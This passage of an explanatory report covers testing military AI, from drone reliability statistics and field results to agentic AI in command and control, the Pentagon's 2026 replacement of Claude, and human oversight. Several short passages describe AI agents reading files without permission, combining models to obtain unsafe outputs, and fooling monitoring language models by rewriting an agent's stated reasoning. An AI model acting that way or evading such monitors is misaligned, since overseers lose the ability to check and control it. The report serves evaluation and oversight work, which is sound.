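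A search cannot find a failure that the simulator cannot represent. In the ACAS X study, the simulated aircraft had sensors without noise, and the pilots always followed instructions after a fixed delay. The search could not find a near collision caused by a false sensor reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. The Department of Defense warns that small errors in the timing of sensor data can also change the results.

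Testers need other methods to find what the simulator leaves out. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a hazard analysis done before the test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Experts mapped how the people and the software controlled the aircraft, and examined how each command could lead to an accident. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, the procedure for handing control from the software to a human was ambiguous in some cases, which a simulation without a human operator would not have revealed.

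### Enemies and failure rates

Testers can use weather records to estimate how often roads are wet, but an enemy can make a rare condition common. Suppose the drone misses the column in 10 per cent of missions in which the enemy covers its trucks with a certain net. The drone will fail because of the net in 1 of 10,000 missions if the enemy uses it in 0.1 per cent of them, but in 1 of 10 if the enemy uses it every time.

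Adaptive stress testing has a related problem. If engineers give the net a low probability because nobody has used it yet, the scoring will steer the search away from it. They could instead assign probabilities only to weather and other chance events, and let the algorithm choose freely among the enemy's possible actions. Sitorus and colleagues take a similar approach with their hostile ships, discouraging abrupt changes of course. This makes the ships' movements more plausible without requiring the researchers to know how often a real ship would make them.

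Defence researchers have not yet tested these methods much against a deliberate opponent. OpenSBT, an open-source search tool that fortiss maintains, has been tried on automatic emergency braking in two driving simulators, with the car-parts maker DENSO. Sofia and colleagues argue that the same search could look for jamming or false satellite signals that make a drone fail. They acknowledge that validation so far covers ordinary faults and unusual situations, but not jamming, false signals or the loss of sensors. They propose studying these conditions in 2026 and 2027 and producing an open benchmark by 2029. Fortiss wants to supply such tools to defence customers, so it is more persuasive when it admits this gap than when it expresses confidence that the method will transfer.

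For the drone, the test centre could report a single failure rate for weather and other chance conditions, together with the operational profile it assumed. For nets, decoys and jamming, it should report separately the share of missions that fail when the enemy uses each one. A commander who learns that the enemy has started using nets could then look up that figure.

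## Whether the tests cover the conditions of use

Live trials depend on an operational profile as much as simulated ones do. A drone's success in every trial supports the conclusion that it will work in use only if several assumptions hold. The testers must have run enough trials to rule out a high failure rate and noticed every failure. The trials must be independent, so that one result does not predict the next. Each condition must have occurred about as often in the trials as it will in use. Testers can use a formula to calculate how many trials they need, but it is much harder to show that the trials resembled the missions.

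### What 300 successes show

Suppose the army has given its reconnaissance drone a thermal camera and widened the mission envelope to include night and smoke. In each trial, a column of trucks drives along a road, and the scout platoon has to send its commander a correct report within five minutes. The platoon succeeds in all 300 trials.

If the platoon fails in a share p of missions, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can look for the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

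(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system succeeds in all n tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a run of n successes would happen less than one time in twenty. For 300 successes, the bound is about 1 per cent. Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect.

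A system must complete 299 trials without a failure to show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, according to Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*. A drone with a fault that occurs once in a hundred missions has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a failure.

A reliable system can also fail the test. A drone that fails only once in 1,000 missions has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. After a failure, the testers may want to keep flying. They could get the same confidence from 473 trials with at most one failure, but only if they chose that plan at the start. If they plan for 299 and extend to 473 after a failure, a drone that fails in 1 per cent of missions has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

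STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics, describes a cheaper standard called the "three times rule", which is unrelated to the rule of three. In its example, a drone must average 100 hours between failures. The programme flies it for 300 hours and accepts at most one failure. Passing gives 80 per cent confidence that the drone meets the requirement. If failures occur at a constant rate, a drone that averages 200 hours, twice the requirement, would fail this test 44 per cent of the time.

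A count of zero also depends on how carefully the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before accepting that a drug caused none. If the drone's testers rely on the scouts' own reports, they may have no record of a column that the platoon missed, whereas trackers on the trucks would show them every one.

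The trials may also not be fully independent. A test centre could fly all 300 in ten days, with the same crew and trucks and one kind of weather each day. If success depends almost entirely on the day's conditions, the centre has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. Spreading the 300 trials over thirty days would give better evidence.

### Smoke at night

The bound of 1 per cent also assumes that the trials were representative of actual use. But only 6 of the 300 trials took place in smoke at night, because the range allowed smoke on just one evening. Six successes give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 per cent, for that condition. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials. The other 294 successes give a bound of 1.0 per cent for all other conditions combined.

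In drug safety, the rule of three also applies to subgroups of patients, such as those of a certain age, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. A large trial may find no harm from a drug but include very few elderly patients, so its result is weaker evidence that the drug is safe for them.

If 20 per cent of the platoon's missions take place in smoke at night, the two bounds together allow an overall failure rate of:

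0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × 1.0% = 8.7%

So the same 300 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to nearly 9 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. The guaranteed confidence also falls from 95 to 90 per cent, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A single calculation covering both groups gives 7.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so combining two separate bounds accounts for little of the increase. The drone may never fail in smoke, but six trials are too few to rule out a high failure rate there.

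The remedy is to fly about 60 of the 300 trials in smoke at night, in line with the profile. If all 60 succeed, the bound for that condition falls to about 5 per cent, and the sum of the two weighted bounds to about 2 per cent.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, extend this reasoning to many conditions. Their team includes researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate the overall failure rate as a weighted sum:

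λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

Here λᵢ is the failure rate in cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that an input in actual use falls into that cell. In their demonstration, a model that classifies points on a square had an estimated error rate of 0.30 per cent when every cell counted equally. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised the estimate for the same model to 0.49 per cent, because the points it tended to get wrong were also common ones. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the same change in weighting lowered the estimate from 10.7 to 3.7 per cent.

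### Covering combinations of conditions

Smoke and darkness are only two of the factors that could affect the drone. Ten factors with three levels each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Testers can instead use combinatorial testing to cover a smaller set, for example every pair of settings at least once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 pairs of settings. Each flight includes 45 of them, and about 15 well-chosen flights can cover all 405.

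Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because most failures come from interactions between a few parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). Accidents with learned systems can also involve several conditions at once. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, cite a camera that failed to recognise a white truck because of what was behind it. A test of white trucks against dark trees, or of dark trucks against the original background, might have found nothing wrong. But a brittle detector can also fail because of details that no tester listed as factors, so experience with ordinary software is only a rough guide.

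Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions. If the drone fails only at night, in smoke, and when the trucks' engines are cold, 15 flights can include every pair of those settings without ever combining all three. Ten factors with three levels each have 3,240 possible combinations of three settings, and 15 flights can cover at most 1,800 of them, so at least 44 per cent remain untested.

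The choice of levels can hide failures too. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that testers must divide continuous factors into a limited number of values. If they fly only in clear air, thin smoke and thick smoke, they may miss a failure that occurs at a density in between.

Coverage is also a poor measure of reliability, because a pair counts as covered after one flight, and a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. The six trials in smoke at night would fully cover that pair. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the range of intended conditions, and representative if its main characteristics occur about as often as in use. The 15 flights could be complete at the level of pairs without being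 at all representative.

Once the drone is in service, the army can compare the combinations in its missions with those in the tests. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure of such differences between datasets and used it to help predict a model's performance. In the notation of *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), it is:

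SDCC(use, test) = |pairs in use but not in the tests| / |pairs in use|

For example, the tests might have included 365 of the 405 pairs, or 90 per cent. If the first 50 missions contain 250 pairs and 40 of those never appeared in the tests, the measure is 40 / 250, or 16 per cent. The army can then test those 40 pairs next. The measure gives no extra weight to common pairs, so the army also needs to check how many missions each untested pair affects.

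Some researchers also measure coverage inside the model. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a tool that searches for inputs producing new combinations of activity among a network's neurons. This takes a lot of computation for large models, and a commander could not learn from high neuron coverage whether a drone had been tested in smoke.

### An unknown theatre

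An army usually has to test equipment before it knows where it will fight. If the test centre has kept separate results for each condition, planners can recalculate the weighted sum once they know the theatre, using how often each condition occurs there.

Project Maven, the US programme that applies AI to surveillance imagery, shows how much a system's overall accuracy can depend on how often each condition occurs. Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but that Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow. If a tenth of the images behind the 60 per cent figure showed snow, Maven's accuracy on the rest was about 63 per cent. The same software would then be about 47 per cent accurate in a theatre where half the images show snow.

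The snow figures are good evidence that conditions matter, but they do not show that Maven got worse over time. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 per cent accuracy a week after the first combat trials began. That figure covered people, vehicles and types of building, so it is not comparable with the later figure for tanks.

Planners also have to estimate how often each condition will occur in the new setting. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest combining records from similar products with simulation and expert judgement. The images used for this don't need labels, which saves a lot of work. But the researchers consider these frequencies difficult to learn from sparse data. They think the task is easier for self-driving cars, because companies have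 records of millions of miles on the road. An army entering a new theatre can look up how often it rains there, but not how often smoke from its own artillery will fill a valley.

Reweighting also cannot supply results for untested conditions, and it magnifies the uncertainty in conditions with few trials, as importance sampling can. Zhao and colleagues mention the cautious option of assuming that the model always fails in untested conditions. If these make up 3 per cent of the expected missions, the assumption adds three percentage points to the drone's estimated failure rate. If they make up 30 per cent, the estimate is too pessimistic to be useful, and the army has to fly more trials or narrow the mission envelope.

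### Factors that nobody recorded

Planners can reweight results only for factors that the testers recorded. In an experiment that a US Air Force general described in 2021, a target-recognition program worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

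This is strong evidence that a change of viewpoint can sharply lower a score, though the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, so the angle may not explain the whole drop. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original account describes a test, not combat.

Developers can add software that flags images unlike those in the training data, so that a scout knows when to distrust the boxes. The European Defence Agency recommends testing a model on data like its training data and on slightly different data, and testing whether it can recognise when data are very different. It also recommends checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. That check would have exposed the fault in the Air Force program if the testers had used images from the second sensor.

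Such software can raise too many false alarms. If 20 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the software flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the familiar ones, it will flag 19 unfamiliar images and 49 familiar ones. Almost three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, and the scouts might begin to ignore them. Testers also have to choose which unfamiliar images to use. If they choose snow and desert, they learn little about whether the software would flag images taken from a new camera angle.

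### Seasons, equipment and users

Other conditions change after the tests. Trees lose their leaves, an enemy buys different trucks, or a unit mounts the camera at a steeper angle to make room for a battery. The simplest remedy is to narrow the mission envelope, for example to summer and the original camera mount, until the centre has flown new trials. This makes the claim about the drone more accurate, but it does not help a platoon that has to watch a road in November, which may fly the drone anyway if it has nothing better.

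Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile while the system is in use, with software that detects sudden changes. If an army expected the drone to meet smoke at night in 2 per cent of missions, it could set an alarm to go off when this happened in three or more missions in any group of 20. The alarm would go off for fewer than one group in a hundred if the share were still 2 per cent, and for about 79 in a hundred if it had risen to 20 per cent. An alarm would indicate that the old average no longer applied, but the army would still need new trials to show how well the drone works in smoke.

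The way people use a system also changes. Scouts who have had a month of good results may fly higher to cover more road, or stop checking fields where the detector has drawn no boxes. A centre can repeat some of the trials with crews who have used the drone for several months, but those crews will have learned habits that suit one area and one enemy.

Recordings from the field can reveal changes that nobody predicted. The National Academies committee describes self-driving cars that save data when the driver and the AI disagree, which reduces the amount engineers have to store and examine. The drone could likewise save images whenever a scout rejects a box or marks a vehicle that has none. However, if the scout and the detector both miss a truck, the drone saves nothing and the most serious error goes unrecorded. Saving a random sample of other images would help, if someone has time to examine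 it.

Units also need a way to send the recordings back. The committee found that many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models assume a constant, fast connection, which forward units often lack, especially in a conflict. It expects some retraining and testing to happen in the field, where there would be fewer specialists and less computing power.

### The HX-2 in trials and at the front

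The HX-2, an AI-equipped attack drone from the German company Helsing, is the clearest recent case of a weapon reported to perform far better in trials than at the front. Helsing reported hit rates "very close to or of 100%" from military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya, according to Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. In Ukraine the drone hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of the German newspaper's investigation.

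The HX-2 scored 5 hits in 14 attempts, or 36 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from about 13 to 65 per cent. Helsing told DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that the drone had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. That is a fair objection to treating 36 per cent as its true hit rate, but 14 attempts are enough to rule out chance as the main explanation for the difference from the trials.

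It is less clear how much of the difference the AI caused. The newspaper blamed unstable video, limited target acquisition and rigid touch controls, and attributed little of the problem to Russian air defences. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that the drones in Ukraine lacked some functions, that jamming disrupted their link to the operator, and that launch catapults failed. The front-line results may therefore come from a different configuration as well as different conditions. Helsing rejected claims of frequent take-off failures and called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

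DW's reporter watched a Ukrainian crew choose a day for an HX-2 flight by checking the wind, rain and cloud cover. The motor failed to start at first, and the crew later aborted the flight because returning clouds made navigation difficult. On the next deployment the drone hit a truck, and the soldiers attributed the hit to better weather. A hit rate from clear days would be too optimistic for a unit that has to fly when an attack begins, whatever the weather.

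The crew's experience also supports the use of field data. A sergeant told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, had performed poorly at first but hit more than half its targets in the area after the company responded to feedback. This is one unit's account, and DW does not report how many flights were made.

Other reports suggest the same but provide less basis for comparison. Ukrainian personnel found that the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone from the US company Anduril, struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Because journalists are more likely to investigate a drone that disappoints than one that works as expected, these cases show that large drops in performance happen but don't establish how common they are.

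### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Helsing told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to the enemy's electronic warfare measures, which kept changing. Camouflage causes a similar problem. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. He considered it better suited to large offensives, where targets are in the open.

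If an enemy learns that the scout drone has trouble in smoke, and can produce smoke every night it moves trucks, the platoon will face smoke on every mission that matters. The 39 per cent bound for smoke at night then applies, and the 294 successes in other conditions do not lower it.

A more careful army could aim to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent in each condition the enemy might choose. This takes 59 trials without a failure per condition, or 1,180 trials for 20 conditions. A red team could reduce the work by finding the few conditions that cause the most trouble, but neither the team nor the trials can cover camouflage that the enemy has not yet invented.

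The enemy's choices are limited too. Smoke generators need fuel, wind can blow the smoke away, and drivers in smoke may lose the road. Intelligence officers can use such limits to estimate how often the enemy could create a condition, which is more realistic than assuming that it always will. But their estimate is a judgement about an opponent, and the 95 per cent confidence from the trials does not apply to it.

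The centre could therefore report the 6 successes in smoke at night separately, with their own bound. Until it has flown more trials in those conditions, a commander who expects smoke at night could post a patrol beside the road.

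## AI agents and models that change after testing

A test centre can freeze a drone's vehicle detector during a test, because the detector changes only when its developer retrains it. A language model used at a headquarters is harder to freeze, because it may give different answers to the same question. If it also has tools and a memory, its behaviour can change within days without any update.

Suppose an officer on a brigade staff pastes ten scouts' reports into a language model and reads its summary. Later the brigade turns the model into an agent, software that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. An officer asks it to track enemy vehicles in a valley and propose where to send the reserve company. The agent decides which databases to search, asks a scout platoon to fly its drone over a road again and stores notes for the next shift. It also delegates tasks to other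 agents, called subagents, such as calculating how much fuel the company needs.

AI agents now take part in command and control, the work of directing forces in a mission. Testers have to examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, or trajectory, because errors build up. If each of 20 steps is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right 82 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, the figure falls to 67 per cent. Real errors are seldom independent, since each step starts from the result of the previous one, so testers need to run whole tasks. They also need to check how the agent reached its answer, because it might make the right recommendation after reading a file it had no permission to open.

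### Agent Network

The US Department of War, the new name for the Pentagon, announced a system of this kind in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Lumbra, which coordinates AI agents, and Palantir, whose Maven Smart System already supports US targeting.

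The Department of War says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. But a commander who chooses from three options depends on the agents to pick those three. If the agents leave out a fourth option that would harm fewer civilians, the commander may never hear of it. A test therefore has to cover the options the agents omit as well as those they propose.

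The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, along with "aggressive timelines". The announcement does not name a tester or give criteria, so it is evidence of little more than an intention to test.

Agent Network is also one of many such projects. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an anonymous intelligence security official from outside the programme describes enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but says keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. This is one official's view, but it is plausible. For example, a test centre with enough staff to examine ten agents a year would never see most of them if every staff section built its own.

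### Eight assumptions behind established tests

The most detailed study of the problem is by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed a dozen people who work in operational testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation or military AI policy. For each practice, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight:

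| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example of each | It combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Specification | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses its sources while it works |
| Specification | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | Someone connects a new database after the test |
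| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | An early difference changes every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows while the version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composition | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Subagents send each other inputs that no tester wrote |
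| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | It produces more than the operator can check |

The study illustrates these problems with hypothetical command posts. In an example about specification, an agent that reallocates units proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" and tries only one may approve the agent without seeing the dangerous kind of move.

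An agent that maintains a shared picture of the sea around a naval task group illustrates the problem of stability. When the watch changes, it gives the next officer its observations and inferences without marking which is which. By the third watch, a guess that a radar contact is a fishing boat could look like a sighting. The software version has not changed since the test, so nothing triggers a retest. Clearing the agent's memory would restore the tested state but remove the main reason for having the agent.

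Subagents that each work well can fail in combination. In one example, a planning system has three subagents, for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings, so they don't fit together. The staff officers who used to write such plans would have talked to each other and might have noticed. Supervision can fail when an agent continuously proposes new tasks for units. The agent determines how many proposals an officer has to check, so the officer has the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest.

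Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses by comparing descriptions of agents with descriptions of test methods, without testing any agents. They worked from public documents, which leave out classified programmes and much of what experienced testers do without writing it down, and they found their interviewees through personal contacts. The study is therefore good evidence about the assumptions behind written procedures, but weaker evidence about how often a bad agent would pass the tests.

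### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent will behave acceptably in a headquarters". They propose ten narrower claims about specification, stability and composition that the methods could support as they mature. The study leaves out supervision for two reasons. Testing it requires research methods for human subjects, which were outside the study's scope, and nobody can judge whether an officer relies too much on an agent without first measuring how well the agent performs.

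One of the narrower claims is that an agent can be trusted in a single role within a stated mission envelope. For example, a brigade might claim only that its agent proposes usable routes for supply convoys in one division's area, using four named databases. Makers of self-driving cars already limit their claims to certain roads, speeds and weather. But a military envelope is harder to define, according to the study, because an enemy is trying to change the conditions.

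Another claim is that software checks the most dangerous actions before they take effect. A rule might require an officer's approval for any order that moves the reserve company. The check runs when the model's text becomes a command to another program, so testers can send it thousands of forbidden commands without predicting why an agent might issue them. This works for rules that a program can apply, but not for one as vague as "Keep the reserve well placed".

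It is harder to show that testers can recognise a bad trajectory. People take a long time to read long records of an agent's actions, so developers increasingly use a second language model to judge them. The study cites Lù and colleagues (2025), who found that no such judge did well on every type of task. It also cites Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who increased false positives by up to 90 per cent by rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged. An enemy who can influence what the agent writes could exploit this weakness. The study recommends using these judges to explore and sort records, and relying on other evidence for certification.

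Testers also need to know how much an agent's results vary from run to run, which they can measure by repeating a task with the same version, tools and starting memory. Suppose the brigade's agent completes a planning task acceptably in 90 of 100 runs, and in 84 of 100 runs a month later. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the results were 900 and 840 out of 1,000, the agent would almost certainly have got worse. According to Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), cited in the study, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

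Claims about a team of agents should be based on tests of the whole team. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The result shows that safe components can form an unsafe system, but the 43 per cent figure does not predict how often a planning team would fail, because the combination was deliberately hostile. To test an ordinary team, testers can put a wrong fuel figure in one subagent's message and see whether another agent flags the error or the figure reaches the commander's plan.

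Many of the methods behind these claims come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them under command-and-control conditions. An evaluator could use them in an assurance case today, but would have to show that each one works for the agent being evaluated.

### How long test evidence stays valid

An agent's "version" has to include more than the model. A test centre should also record the instructions the agent works under, its tools, its permissions, its subagents and the contents of its memory. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing it. The centre and the army can then agree on what will trigger a retest:

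| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | Possible retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Nearly everything about the agent's behaviour | All mission tasks, the red team's attacks and the trial with officers |
| A new tool or data source | Claims about what the agent can do and read | Tasks that use it, and attempts to misuse it |
| A new subagent | Results for the team of agents | Whole-team tasks with planted errors |
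| Several weeks of new memory | Results from an empty memory | The same tasks with a copy of the current memory |
| A shift in behaviour with no known cause | The measured baseline | A search for the cause, then the affected tasks |

Full retests are expensive, and there may be little time for them, since the Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of their release. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from medical regulation, where the regulator approves a limited range of future changes in advance. For example, an army could let its engineers reword an agent's instructions without a full retest as long as the agent still passes its regression tests.

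The centre can check how memory has affected an agent by keeping a frozen copy of the version it tested and giving that copy a sample of the inputs the fielded agent receives. If the two disagree about where to place reserve forces in 3 per cent of cases in the first week and 15 per cent in the sixth, the fielded agent's behaviour has changed, probably because of its memory. Officers still have to examine the cases on which the two disagree, because the fielded agent may have learned something useful about the area, and the comparison does not show which of them is right.

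Monitoring in service can miss a slow decline if the baseline moves with recent results. Suppose an agent's success rate falls by half a percentage point each week, and an alarm goes off when the rate drops five points below the average of the previous four weeks. Each week's rate is only 1.25 points below that average, so the alarm never goes off, even though the rate has fallen ten points after 20 weeks. An alarm that compared each week with the original test would have gone off after about ten weeks. The study recommends keeping a fixed, validated reference for this reason.

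Some uncertainty remains even with good monitoring. Richard and colleagues want each uncertainty to have an owner and a condition under which the approval expires. For example, a brigade's approval might lapse after 90 days unless a named officer renews it based on fresh results. Ninety days would be a guess, because the study finds no established way to decide how much change in behaviour should lead to a retest or withdrawal. An expiry date also works only if the army schedules the retest beforehand, because staff will probably go on using the agent if its approval lapses during a battle.

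### The replacement of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon had to quickly replace Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, as the main language model on its classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) available there. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. Around the start of March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, with six months to phase out its products. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the blacklisting in September.

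Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's systems would involve more than installing another model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*), but sources told Defense One that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and re-validate that the replacements worked as the military expected. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Maven also depended on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, and that, according to one source, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

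The Pentagon began comparing other models in March, with 25 "power users" who already relied heavily on AI in five military commands around the world. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (The Star, 2026) reports that a senior official told Bloomberg the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that varying the prompts helped to get the best results from each. This is direct evidence that results for one model did not carry over to the next. It also complicates the comparison, because prompts that users had refined on Claude would put its rivals at a disadvantage. If experts instead rewrite the prompts for each model, the result depends partly on their skill, and an ordinary staff officer may do worse.

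The official gave no scores or rankings. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on classified networks. By 10 September about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

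*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Both Sankar and Michael have an interest in a smooth transition, and neither speed nor popularity shows whether the new models summarise intelligence as accurately as the old one. A missing sentence in a summary may go unnoticed for months. The change took about seven months, well under the contractor's estimate. The estimate may have been too high, or the Pentagon may have retested less than the contractor expected, but the published accounts don't show which.

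Security approval does not show how well a model performs either. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, in August after clearing a security level for sensitive data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That clearance concerns how a system stores and processes data, so a model could meet it and still misread documents.

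Some of the work on Claude would still have been useful for its successors, since test tasks, correct answers and definitions of the mission can be reused. The scores and the red team's findings cannot be. An attack that failed against Claude might succeed against Grok, for example. The Pentagon now wants several models available at once, which makes it less dependent on one company but requires more testing. If three models each support ten kinds of task, there are 30 combinations to test, and a new version of one model makes the results for ten of them out of date.

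### Testing the officer together with the agent

Users also have to learn a new model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines, told Scientific American that the risk might be slightly higher just after one model replaces another. Officers had learned which of Claude's outputs to double-check, and they might keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

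Long experience with a reliable system creates the opposite problem. Richard and colleagues summarise research in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation failed. In studies of people supervising ships and vehicles remotely, the time available was one of the best predictors of whether they could take over successfully, and often mattered more than experience. Explanations from the system don't reliably help, because some add to the workload and some make a wrong answer look more plausible.

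A headquarters can run out of time to check an AI agent's proposals when the agent starts making them faster, even if nobody decided to reduce checking. Suppose an officer needs 90 seconds to check a proposal properly. If the agent makes one every two minutes, the officer can check them all. If it makes one every 20 seconds during an attack, 180 arrive in an hour and the officer can check only 40. The officer has to approve the other 140 on trust, reject them unread or leave them until they are useless.

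The share of proposals that officers approve is a poor measure of oversight. It rises when the agent gets better, and also when officers stop paying attention. Testers can separate the two by planting wrong proposals. In this example, each of two officers receives 200 proposals, of which 20 are wrong:

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
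| Sound proposals rejected | 2 of 180 | 16 of 180 |
| All proposals approved | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |

Two officers may each approve 90 per cent of an agent's proposals, even though one catches nearly all the errors and the other misses most of them. A trial should also record how long each officer takes to notice an error and whether the correction arrives before the order goes out. Testers can pause the exercise, cover the screens and ask where the enemy's main force is. An officer who can't answer is unlikely to notice when the agent gets the location wrong.

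Testers should also vary the pace at which the agent makes proposals. If officers catch 18 of 20 errors when a proposal arrives every two minutes, but only 7 of 20 when one arrives every 20 seconds, the army knows that its human safeguard fails at the faster pace. It could then limit the agent's output or add a second officer. The test needs more than a few officers because some people are much more careful than others, so testing one officer on 200 proposals reveals little about the rest of the staff.

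Planted errors can also make a trial's results too optimistic. Officers who see an error in every tenth proposal will stay alert. If the real agent is wrong once in 500 proposals, they may have stopped looking by the time an error appears. Longer trials with fewer errors are more realistic but provide fewer chances to measure whether officers catch them. A centre could run a short trial with many errors to compare screen designs, then plant a few errors over several weeks of ordinary exercises to see how vigilant the staff remain.

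### Models that recognise a test

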